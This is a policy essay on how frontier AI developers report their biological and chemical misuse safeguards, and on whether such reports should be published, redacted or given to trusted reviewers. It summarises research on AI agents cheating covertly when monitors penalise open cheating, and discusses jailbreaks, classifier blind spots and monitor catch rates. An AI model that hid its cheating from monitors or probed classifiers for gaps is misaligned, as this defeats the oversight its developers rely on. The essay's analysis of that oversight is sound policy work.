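Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, was Google's closest counterpart to the ChatGPT agent disclosure. It covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on hard problems. The company reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google had not yet determined whether the model had also reached the critical level, but as a precaution it had added protections that "based on an internal safety case, address the risks we have identified". Google's internal Responsibility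 and Safety Council made the release decisions.

Google said it was withholding the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". It listed its measures against CBRN misuse under five headings: threat modelling, interventions in the model and the surrounding system, usage monitoring, action against abusive accounts, and red-teaming of the protections. The descriptions are very general. For instance, Google wrote that the interventions "prevent the model from providing dangerous responses", which is the purpose of any such safeguard.

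*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing several developers, found almost no information about safeguards in Google's report. According to the essay, Google had not even specified that it used classifiers to block harmful answers, let alone how robust they were. Google DeepMind did report that its score on an automated text-safety test had improved by 16.3 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave only the change, so readers can't tell how many violations remained. The policies behind the test also cover general content such as hate speech and harassment, as well as dangerous material.

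In November, Google DeepMind published a separate document on severe risks for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model had not reached even the CBRN alert threshold, and later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Google kept protections in place as a precaution.

Gemini 3 Pro received a lower risk classification than the older Deep Think, probably more because Google had changed its standard than because the newer model was less capable. In August, the critical level referred to significant help for a "low-resourced actor" that would substantially increase the person's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it referred to help for low- to medium-resourced actors that would add expected harm "at severe scale". Google said the new approach was better calibrated to real-world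 harm, which may be right. On the report's biology benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory tasks and showed no statistically significant change on a virology test. The classification also matters for disclosure, because Google's policy, as ConductAtlas describes it, requires a safety case for models with critical capabilities.

Outside groups also tested Gemini 3 Pro, though Google DeepMind's CBRN section identifies them only as "third party evaluator(s)". The group that worked on chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for technically trained users but offered others little, and sometimes made things worse. Another rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. These tests measured how much the model could help an attacker, not how hard its safeguards were to defeat.

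### xAI

xAI was late with both its policy and its model card. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated risk policy within three months. It took six. In the meantime, the company released its Grok 4 model. The software developer Simon Willison noted the lack of a model card on 10 July, in a post on his blog (Willison (2025) was writing about the launch), and there was still none a week later, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The card that xAI eventually published is dated 20 August, almost six weeks after Willison's post.

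The new policy, the Risk Management Framework, has the same date. In it, xAI (2025) listed kinds of information that it "may publish" and reserved the right to redact them to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property. It said it might also give unredacted versions to vetted red-teamers or government agencies "as necessities dictate", but it didn't commit to publishing or sharing anything. The framework calls for designated "risk owners" inside the company but doesn't require a safeguard report or name a body that would have to approve one.

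xAI's framework is specific about the threat model. xAI named the steps at which it limits help with biological and chemical weapons: planning, getting around controls on supplies, acquiring dangerous materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen's traits, and using certain laboratory methods. It also gave examples of those methods and named organisations that had helped identify the steps, including SecureBio and the US standards agency NIST. Google had withheld the details of its threat model to prevent misuse. Its unpublished version may well be more detailed, but the developers disagreed about how much of a threat model is safe to publish.

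xAI also set a numerical limit, which neither OpenAI nor Google did in the documents discussed here. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. The limit is fairly loose, since someone with 20 restricted questions could get an answer to about one of them even without rephrasing any. Still, it gave outsiders a standard against which to compare a result.

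But xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) doesn't report the result. It gives figures for a different test, which used thousands of requests in six languages for help with many kinds of crime. Grok 4 answered 0% of these, or at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. Because the figures are rounded, a reported 0.00 could still mean several answers per thousand. The larger problem is that the requests showed clear criminal intent, whereas someone seeking biological help could pose as a researcher.

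xAI published even less evidence about its filters. It said it had deployed "narrow, topically-focused filters" against biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but it gave no figures on how many harmful requests they caught or how often they blocked harmless ones, and it reported no outside attempt to defeat them. By xAI's own account, these protections were important because the web version of Grok 4, with safeguards removed, scored 71% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts scored 22.1%.

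AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized xAI for relying on the protections for safety without red-teaming them. The essay comparing the developers called xAI's claims dubious.

xAI was unusually open about one safeguard. Much of Grok 4's refusal behaviour came from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation, and xAI published these prompts for its consumer products. The published set wasn't always complete. Willison noted that after offensive outputs from Grok in July, an official account blamed instructions that were missing from it.

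In its November *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI said it trained its filters on a mix of artificial and real user data and used Grok itself to generate attacks on them. xAI's revised framework (2025), written at the end of December for a new California law, kept both the redaction clause and the 1-in-20 limit.

### The four developers compared

The table covers each developer's main biological or CBRN disclosure in 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro added where they differ.

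| Developer | Threat model | List of safeguards | Test numbers | Outside testing | Marked redactions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Main assumptions public; details withheld | Detailed | Many, though the human tests mostly used earlier versions | Large public challenge, invited testers and bounties | Two omissions identified; others unmarked | With the release |
| OpenAI | Two routes and criteria for critical steps; steps withheld | Detailed | Separate results for each automated layer, plus red-teaming | Named organisations and the British institute, with findings | None; general notice that the internal report contains more | With the release |
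| Google DeepMind | Details withheld | Five general headings | No figures given with the list | Unnamed groups tested the CBRN capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro | None in the text; threat-model details openly withheld | Deep Think: with the release; 2.5 Pro: at least two weeks after |
| xAI | Five restricted steps, with examples | Short | Refusal rates; none for the filters | None reported for biological safeguards | None; the framework permits redaction | Almost six weeks after the release |

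No developer marked omissions throughout its document. Google clearly identified one omission, but it published so little else about its protections that knowing about the omission doesn't help much.

Publishing on release day lets customers and researchers see the evidence as soon as they can use the model, but outsiders can't dispute the argument before the company acts on it. In 2025, only testers and government institutes with early access could influence the safeguards before launch, and OpenAI's system cards show that they did.

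### Changes in 2026

OpenAI kept its 2025 framework, so its rules on publishing safeguard information did not change. Its September work on safety cases covered training runs, not misuse.

Google's account of its safeguards remained general. Google (2026) described safety filters and "conditional system instructions" as extra layers of protection outside the model in its report on responsible AI. It had already mentioned safety filtering in the Deep Think card.

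xAI changed its rules more visibly. In April, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company claimed that its input filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, a claim that doesn't cover disguised requests. The framework that took effect on 30 June follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. In the same revision, xAI (2026) dropped the redaction clause, the named benchmarks and the 1-in-20 limit. The company promised to document the results of its assessments, but that doesn't oblige it to publish them. Without the limit, outsiders have also lost the one numerical standard against which they could have judged its biological safeguards.

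## The case for keeping full reports confidential

In 2025 the developers' reasons for withholding details included the risk of misuse, trade secrets and unfinished analyses. Together with the literature on dangerous knowledge, these reasons yield four separate arguments:

- a precise description of the protections shows attackers what they miss
- a detailed threat model can guide someone who wants to make a weapon
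- publication gives trade secrets to rivals and may breach contracts or export rules
- staff write more frankly if nobody will use the text against them

Each argument justifies withholding different parts of a report. In its current policy, Anthropic combines the first two under "public safety considerations" and splits the third into legal compliance and intellectual property. It does not list frankness. The only other reason it lists is personal privacy, which rarely requires more than removing names.

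In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) made the general case against assuming that more information is always better. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard involves a general idea from which a capable person could work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone highlights a potent fact that was already public. Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so his paper gives reasons to consider withholding information but no rule for when to do it.

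### What a classifier covers and what it misses

A full report might list the pathogens and laboratory techniques that a classifier blocks, with examples of blocked and permitted requests. Someone planning an attack could then look for a useful technique that isn't on the list, or word a request to resemble the permitted examples. Bostrom called this kind of risk an enemy hazard, because the information makes an adversary stronger.

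Some protections are more sensitive than others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that describing how a company trains its model to behave well will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but describing its monitors or classifiers could. They were writing about models that companies use internally, but the distinction applies to public products too.

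The argument also applies to other safeguards that an attacker could prepare for. For example, an applicant who knew the criteria for customer vetting could invent a company that met them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic removed parts of its accounts of customer vetting, the bug bounty and the monitoring of online black markets, and one entire section from its list of protections. It cited public safety each time.

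Some of this material becomes less useful to attackers over time. A working jailbreak is most dangerous before the company fixes it, and afterward it is dangerous mainly if variations still work. In such cases, the argument for confidentiality supports delaying publication rather than keeping the material secret permanently.

The argument is much harder to apply to aggregate test results. An attacker who reads OpenAI's statement that its monitor caught 83.8% of a difficult test set learns that some requests get through, but not which ones. An attacker would also gain little from knowing how many hours red-teamers spent or what standard of proof the company applied. The risk of disclosing known limits depends on the limit. Admitting that a trial had too few participants mainly helps people who are assessing the evidence, but attackers can directly exploit an admission that the classifier performs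 badly in a particular language.

Publishing a low score could steer attackers towards the weakest product, as defenders of confidentiality might argue, but Anthropic has accepted a comparable risk elsewhere. In the part of its February report about sabotage by its own AI models, it disclosed that a monitor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It also conceded that human review of its coding agents' commands appeared weak against even simple disguises. The cases differ because outsiders can't exploit gaps in an internal system as easily as gaps in a public product, but Anthropic evidently did not think that publishing a monitor's score would make the monitor ineffective.

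### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security has a standard objection to this kind of secrecy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. The modern principle is that only the key should need to be secret. The design is the method of scrambling messages. Many people have to know it, and it is hard to replace. The key is a short secret value that users can change easily. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even someone who fully understands a sound design has no practical way to guess the key. Publishing the design also lets honest experts find its mistakes.

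Applied to safeguards, the principle suggests that a classifier shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Defenders of confidentiality answer that a learned classifier has no separate key. Training produces one set of numerical weights, which determines both what the classifier blocks and what it misses. Many users face the same classifier, so a trick that works for one person may well work for others. The company can retrain it, but the new version may share the old one's weaknesses, whereas a fresh random key makes knowledge of the old key useless for new messages. An attacker with the weights could also search for gaps offline without risking an account ban.

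This answer is convincing for the weights, the training examples and the exact thresholds. It is much less convincing for the general design, and Anthropic has already published the technique behind its classifiers. Kerckhoffs's practical concern still applies, because attackers may eventually learn how the system behaves by sending a classifier many requests and seeing which ones it blocks. Secrecy may only delay them, and for how long is an empirical question. A developer whose safety argument relies on that delay should say so, because the protection will weaken as knowledge of the system spreads.

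### What a threat model gives away

A detailed threat model can be dangerous even if every safeguard works, because it describes how someone could make a weapon. To decide what to block, a developer works out which weapons are most feasible, where novices get stuck and what advice would help them continue. These facts can help an attacker even if each is already in a textbook. As Bostrom pointed out, someone planning harm has to search through countless possible methods, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. Defenders' analysis of the worst vulnerabilities therefore becomes more useful to attackers as it improves.

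A company can retrain a classifier after an attacker finds a blind spot, but it can't undo the disclosure of a ranking of pathogens by feasibility, which could remain useful for years. A reader could also use the ranking with another company's model, or without any AI. The details of a threat model are therefore the best candidate for indefinite secrecy. For novel kinds of weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning pathways and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection and response.

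The argument for confidentiality applies to the names of agents, the critical steps, and the test questions based on them, but not to the attacker's assumed education, budget and time, or the method for deciding which steps matter. OpenAI published its criteria for critical steps in 2025 but withheld the steps themselves. In its February report, Anthropic explained why it prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It expects that a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give others a chance to notice. A developer could also disclose how many critical steps it identified and whether it tested its safeguards against all of them, without naming any.

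### Trade secrets, contracts and export rules

A safeguard report may reveal how a company generates training data or makes a classifier efficient enough to run on every message. Bostrom called the risk that another firm will obtain such knowledge an intellectual property hazard. He added that this can affect whole industries, because firms find it harder to profit from research that others can copy. Even limited sharing carries some risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work with several AI companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

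Anthropic's policy also mentions legal limits on disclosure from export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. A company can't waive export rules, but it chooses its contracts and can ask a cloud provider or customer to permit disclosure. A confidentiality clause therefore explains an omission but doesn't show that it was necessary.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for hiding safeguards than for hiding what makes a model capable. If a rival copies a company's better bioweapons classifier, the company may lose an advantage, but the public is probably safer. Commercial secrecy can justify withholding model size, costs, training methods and customers' names, but it gives little reason to withhold whether testers found a universal jailbreak, how long it took them, or why the company considered the result acceptable.

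### Frankness

A safeguard report is useful to executives only if staff are willing to write that a test was poor or a protection isn't ready. If they expect journalists, regulators or opposing lawyers to quote them, they may soften the wording or raise the problem only in conversation. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own governance closely, though they consider most such risks manageable.

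Economists have studied the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates and whose deliberations became more transparent in 1993. A 2008 study cited by Bostrom found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts had stifled dissent and seemed to reduce the quality of debate. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used computational methods to analyse what members said. It found evidence that transparency made them more conformist, but also that it had a beneficial "discipline" effect, which seemed to outweigh the conformity.

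Some disagreements may only have become less visible. Calomiris (2020) wrote that committee members negotiated potentially embarrassing ones outside the meeting. The Federal Reserve's governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Publicity is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the regional reserve bank presidents, who sat on the same committee, still dissented about 3.6 times a year, compared with 4.6 before 1994.

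There is also a theory of how punishment can encourage concealment, although it concerns AI models in training, not people. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, considers an AI agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that a task is impossible. The developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Covert cheating then pays better than open cheating if

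d(open) − d(covert) > c

where each d is the chance of detection and c is the cost of concealment as a fraction of the reward. If the monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of covert cheating, for example, concealment is worthwhile whenever it costs less than half the reward. Covert cheating still has to pay better than honest work to prevail. By analogy, a company that punishes staff for every weakness they admit may get fewer admissions without getting fewer weaknesses.

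The analogy is suggestive at best. Hochberg acknowledges that the model's relevance to training large language models is untested, and the same paper's reanalysis of published training runs does not show that penalties increased concealment. Large gaps between performance on visible tests and on the full set, a possible sign of cheating, appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and 14% of runs with the largest penalty. Hochberg's remedies include rewarding honest reports of failure, checking a sample of them, and reporting incidents to an independent body. A company that keeps its safeguard reports from all outsiders may protect the people who write them, but it loses the independent check. For some safety reports, aviation law tries to provide both that protection and an independent check.

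Frankness is a good reason to protect drafts, internal comments and the names of staff who disagreed, but a poor reason to withhold findings. Almost any unfavourable finding could embarrass someone, so the same argument could justify withholding nearly all of them. Developers can also be frank in public about some embarrassing facts. Anthropic's policy commits it to making Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative", and in August 2026 the company disclosed that it had run contractor chats without its bioweapons filters. The Next Web noted that the same report contained a redacted incident, so the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic publishes every embarrassing fact.

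### Narrow redactions with reasons

Confidentiality is most defensible when it draws on all four arguments but treats none of them as grounds for withholding a whole report. The developer removes only information that would cause a specific harm, marks each omission and explains the kind of harm. Bostrom's own warnings support this restraint. He observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. For a safeguard report, the division between published and withheld material might look like this:

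| Part of the report | Withhold | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Agents, critical steps and their ranking | Assumed attacker, method of analysis, share of critical steps tested |
| Classifiers | Weights, thresholds, training examples and exact coverage | General design, broad domains covered, aggregate results |
| Red-teaming | Attack methods that still work | Hours, level of access, number of successful attacks |
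| Vetting and monitoring | Screening criteria, intelligence sources and alarm triggers | Number of exempt users, error rates, response times |
| Partners and customers | Names and technical details under legal protection | Whether protections differ between platforms |
| Conclusion | Nothing, in most cases | Standard of proof, remaining risk, limits of the evidence |

The reasons for redactions also need to be specific. In its February report, Anthropic mostly repeated that it had redacted content "for public safety considerations", and one item in a list of changes to its safeguards is only the word "Redacted". Readers can't tell from the repeated note whether the missing text would help someone make a weapon or help someone evade a safeguard, in which case the company might be able to publish it after fixing the safeguard. A better note might read: "We removed two sentences about how we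 screen applicants because they would help an impostor pass."

Marking where text was removed carries a small risk. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and a black bar beside one named protection could point to a weakness. The developer can reduce that risk by stating how many passages it removed from a section and what they concerned, without showing exactly where they were. Readers would still know what kind of evidence was missing, and could ask someone with the full text whether that evidence changes the conclusion.

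## The case for publishing safeguard reports

People who favour publication, including academics and groups that rate AI companies, want a developer to release its full argument and justify each redaction, rather than choose what to put in a separate summary.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the case in detail. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant partly to make developers' safety practices more transparent. The report calls for transparency about a model's risks, the measures a developer takes against them, how those measures relate to the risks, and the safety cases that justify the developer's decisions. Together, these would cover most of a safeguard report. The report doesn't endorse any particular law.

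The supporters are not entirely independent of one another. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also worked with Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The California report relied on the previous edition's scores as evidence that the industry is opaque. In that edition, developers averaged 31% on transparency about their measures against risk.

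### Why a conclusion is not enough

A developer writes its own safeguard report, decides whether the argument is good enough, chooses what the public sees, and makes money from releasing the model. After months of work towards a launch, even honest staff may interpret an ambiguous test result generously, and may believe an awkward finding is too minor for the summary.

Bommasani and colleagues point to two industries in which this kind of conflict did great damage. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they funded public statements that emphasised uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that risk evaluations should not be "solely controlled by and visible to" those with a commercial interest in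 the technology.

These precedents show that companies can conceal damaging research for decades, but not that AI developers are doing so. They also weaken the argument that confidentiality makes staff more frank. Lawsuits eventually made the tobacco companies' evidence public, so a developer can't guarantee that a candid report will stay private.

The conflict of interest would matter less if outsiders could check the work. Suppose one developer commissioned 500 hours of attacks and its testers found no universal jailbreak, while another stopped after 20 hours with several jailbreaks still unfixed. Both could announce that they considered their safeguards sufficient, and both might believe it. Readers may infer something from what each company leaves out, but they can't tell from the announcements alone which company has a sound argument.

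Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose the conditions of outside testing as well as the results. These conditions include how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. Without these details, the public might mistake a short, tightly controlled test for an assurance of safety.

### What more readers would add

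Publication also lets more people look for errors. For example, any reader of Anthropic's 2025 report could spot that a table row didn't match the company's description of it.

Publishing these documents also lets outsiders question the raters' own work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' published safety policies. It reported that no company had specified a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But xAI's August 2025 framework contained its 1-in-20 limit. The raters may have had a reason for not counting it.

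A careful amateur could find both of these inconsistencies. But judging whether a classifier covers the right pathogens requires a specialist, and few specialists may have time to read a long report unpaid. Readers also can't tell from a report whether its figures are true. A developer willing to misstate its results in a summary could also misstate them in the full report, though a longer text would give it more chances to contradict itself. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is often insufficient without independent verification, and describe their approach as "trust but verify".

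Other companies could also learn from published reports. Researchers have reused jailbreaks designed for one language model against many others, so an account of how one company's safeguards failed could help its rivals fix the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified public disclosures to encourage a "race to the top", because a company with unusually poor protections would attract scrutiny.

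Stelling and colleagues measured how much companies could raise their scores by copying one another's published commitments. On risk treatment, which includes misuse safeguards, the median company scored 21%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison of safeguard reports because most full texts are secret.

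Learning of this kind doesn't always require publication, since developers could exchange reports privately and regulators could demand confidential copies. Publication is more useful to people nobody thought to include in these arrangements, such as academics, small developers and foreign regulators. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology.

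### Security and "transparency washing"

The California report argues that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. But it says anyone disclosing a specific vulnerability should first warn the companies that can fix it. Much of a safeguard report, such as a classifier's error rate, falls between general risk details and specific vulnerabilities.

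The authors also "strongly believe" that the industry has not reached the Pareto frontier, the point at which it could become more transparent only by giving up something else, such as security or trade secrets. If they are right, companies can start by publishing information that would do little harm to release, such as facts their competitors already know. Developers also already write safeguard reports for internal use, so publishing them would mainly require redaction.

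This is a judgment about the industry as a whole, and the paper doesn't test it on individual safeguard reports. Even if it is correct, it gets weaker as companies disclose more, because once they have published everything that is easy and harmless to publish, they will have to weigh the drawbacks of publishing the rest.

Other scholars worry about "transparency washing," the pursuit of disclosure without any substantive improvement. A company could publish a long report, get credit for its openness, and leave its safeguards unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure to the public is much more likely to produce accountability, because governments, the media, civil society and researchers can all act on it. They also call for a concrete plan for using the information.

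For safeguard reports, such a plan could specify who must respond when a reader finds a serious flaw. Otherwise, a developer could publish a weak argument on release day and ignore the criticism.

### How raters treat missing information

Groups that rate developers have to decide how to treat information that a company doesn't disclose. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies on their safety practices. The transparency index, the SaferAI study and the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* each handle missing information differently.

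| Rating | Method | Transparency scores | Undisclosed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure | Average 40.69 out of 100; IBM highest at 95, xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 | Earns no point, with limited exceptions |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety policies, 65 weighted criteria scored from 0% to 100% | 0% to 77% for sharing evaluation results | Scores 0% if the policy doesn't mention it |
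| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, letter grades from a panel of seven experts | D- to B+ for information sharing | Left largely to the experts' judgment; some topics omitted |

In the transparency index, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The overall average was 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's summary page, also notes that the team had set a higher standard for several indicators.

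Five of the 100 indicators fall under model mitigations. They cover which protections the company built into the model, which risks each one addresses, how well they work, whether outsiders can reproduce the tests, and how the company prevents theft of the model. A company that says nothing gets no point, but if a contract forbids disclosure, the company will generally get the point for explaining that obligation clearly.

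Information can also seem to be missing because the raters didn't find it. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, submitted no report to the index, so Wan and colleagues searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found for eight. The team combined the results, but the gaps show how easily readers can miss disclosures scattered across many documents. A single published safeguard report would reduce that problem.

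Stelling and colleagues scored only each company's safety policy, so the test evidence in Anthropic's published safeguard report did not count. Anthropic still came first overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. On sharing evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The raters disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped to write the policy of the third-placed company, G42.

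The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D. The grades cover matters such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, has signed voluntary commitments, and answered the institute's own survey. None of the ten indicators directly assesses what a company has published about its misuse safeguards, so the grades are weak evidence of how well companies report on them.

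The institute treated missing evidence in different ways. When its experts graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F. The institute didn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about it.

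Elsewhere in the index, the institute was less careful to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something didn't happen. It stated that no company conducts human uplift trials, which measure how much AI helps people cause harm, on the flagship models it assessed. But its evidence came mainly from public documents, which could show only that no company had reported such a trial.

### Good safeguards that nobody can see

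Under these scoring rules, a developer with excellent but secret safeguards could in principle earn none of the transparency index's five points for model mitigations, while a rival that published thorough evidence of its weak protections could earn all five.

That is reasonable for an index that measures only disclosure, but customers or legislators may mistake the score for a measure of safety. IBM's score of 95 reflects what it disclosed about training data, energy use and many other subjects. It doesn't show that IBM's models are harder to misuse than Anthropic's.

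The rule could also reward dangerous disclosures. To get the point for reproducible tests, a developer must publish the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. For a biological safeguard, these could include questions about the most dangerous steps in making a weapon, or jailbreaks that still work.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documentation. But they chose criteria that they think companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They also note that a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep, and argue that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute likewise concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and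 that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

The reply is persuasive for information that is safe to publish, since a company with good safeguards can raise its score by disclosing it. It is less persuasive where disclosure would help attackers, because a low score then penalises a company for being careful. A better scale would distinguish "no evidence" from "evidence of weakness" and give credit for a marked redaction with a specific reason, as the transparency index does for contracts. Stelling and colleagues partly do this by rewarding third-party audits on some criteria even when a company has made no firm public commitment.

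Ratings also seem to put only modest pressure on the largest developers. Seven companies submitted reports to the transparency index in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, ratings alone are unlikely to lead them to publish full safeguard reports.

### What developers would publish and withhold

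Few supporters of publication want developers to publish everything. Bommasani and colleagues would let companies delay publishing details of specific vulnerabilities and give sensitive commercial information to the government instead of the public. They also accept that the right audience may sometimes be a government agency or a certified auditor.

In practice, this position differs less from a narrow policy of confidentiality than it might seem. Under both, developers would publish overall test results and withhold working attacks. The larger difference is that supporters of publication would put the burden on the developer to justify each omission. They would also expect the developer to show which safeguard addresses which risk.

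Threat models are harder to agree on. xAI named five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues regard as the industry's leading practice, whereas Google and OpenAI withheld comparable details. A list of broad steps at least lets biologists point out a missing one. They would need the more dangerous details to judge whether the safeguards match the threats, and only someone who has read both the public and confidential versions can say whether those details change the conclusion.

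## The case for giving full reports to trusted reviewers

Supporters of outside review accept that the public can't see everything in a safeguard report if someone independent of the developer reads the full text and says whether the parts withheld from the public matter. For example, the public may not need to know which pathogens a classifier covers if a biologist with no stake in the product has compared the list with the threat model and can say publicly whether they match.

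Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a plan to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. The company intends to do this because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

Readers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. They have little reason to trust the verdict of a reviewer who sees only part of the record, lacks the right expertise, depends on the developer or can't publish bad news.

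### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the most detailed written rules on redaction. Anthropic has broad discretion over what it redacts from the public version of a Risk Report, as long as it discloses each redaction, but it can redact the reviewers' copy only for legal reasons. A footnote specifies that it cannot redact that copy merely because something is sensitive or might leak.

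Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report meets the first condition only if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the risk. The wording suggests that the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgment alone.

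A model crosses the automation threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that points to further acceleration. Neither test concerns weapons, so heavy redaction of a misuse section isn't enough to require a review.

Once a report meets both conditions, at least one outside reviewer must see each section, including the one on misuse. Anthropic can divide the work by expertise, so a biosecurity group could review the misuse section. Reviews that the trust requests may be private.

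The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the company's executives have approved the report, and the public can already use many of the models it covers. A review on this schedule can correct the record and influence later decisions, but it usually comes too late to affect a launch. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board and trust consider the report.

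Anthropic must choose reviewers who have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. It consults the board on the choice and needs the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

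The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also answer four questions about the redactions. Suppose that a misuse section hid the number of universal jailbreaks testers had found and gave "public safety" as the reason. The reviewers would address:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, in this case a red-teaming result
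- **Justification:** whether they accept public safety as a reason for hiding a number
- **Balance:** whether the redaction fairly weighs Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether the number matters to any point on which they disagree with Anthropic

The last question doesn't cover reviewers who agree with Anthropic because of evidence the public can't see. The redaction is just as important to readers in that case, but the policy doesn't ask the reviewers to say that their agreement depends on it. They could volunteer this, since the policy lets them publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information. Even if the reviewers find the redactions reasonable, readers may still need the missing text. A list of dangerous laboratory steps, for example, may be too hazardous to publish but essential to the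 argument.

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. Its policy also requires a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its judgments about risk were sound.

### Governments as confidential readers

In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had given safeguard reports in confidence to two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as part of voluntary testing agreements. The institutes also received details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the content policy, including specific requests the classifiers should block. They could test prototypes before launch, and models with no safeguards, some of them, or all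 of them. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

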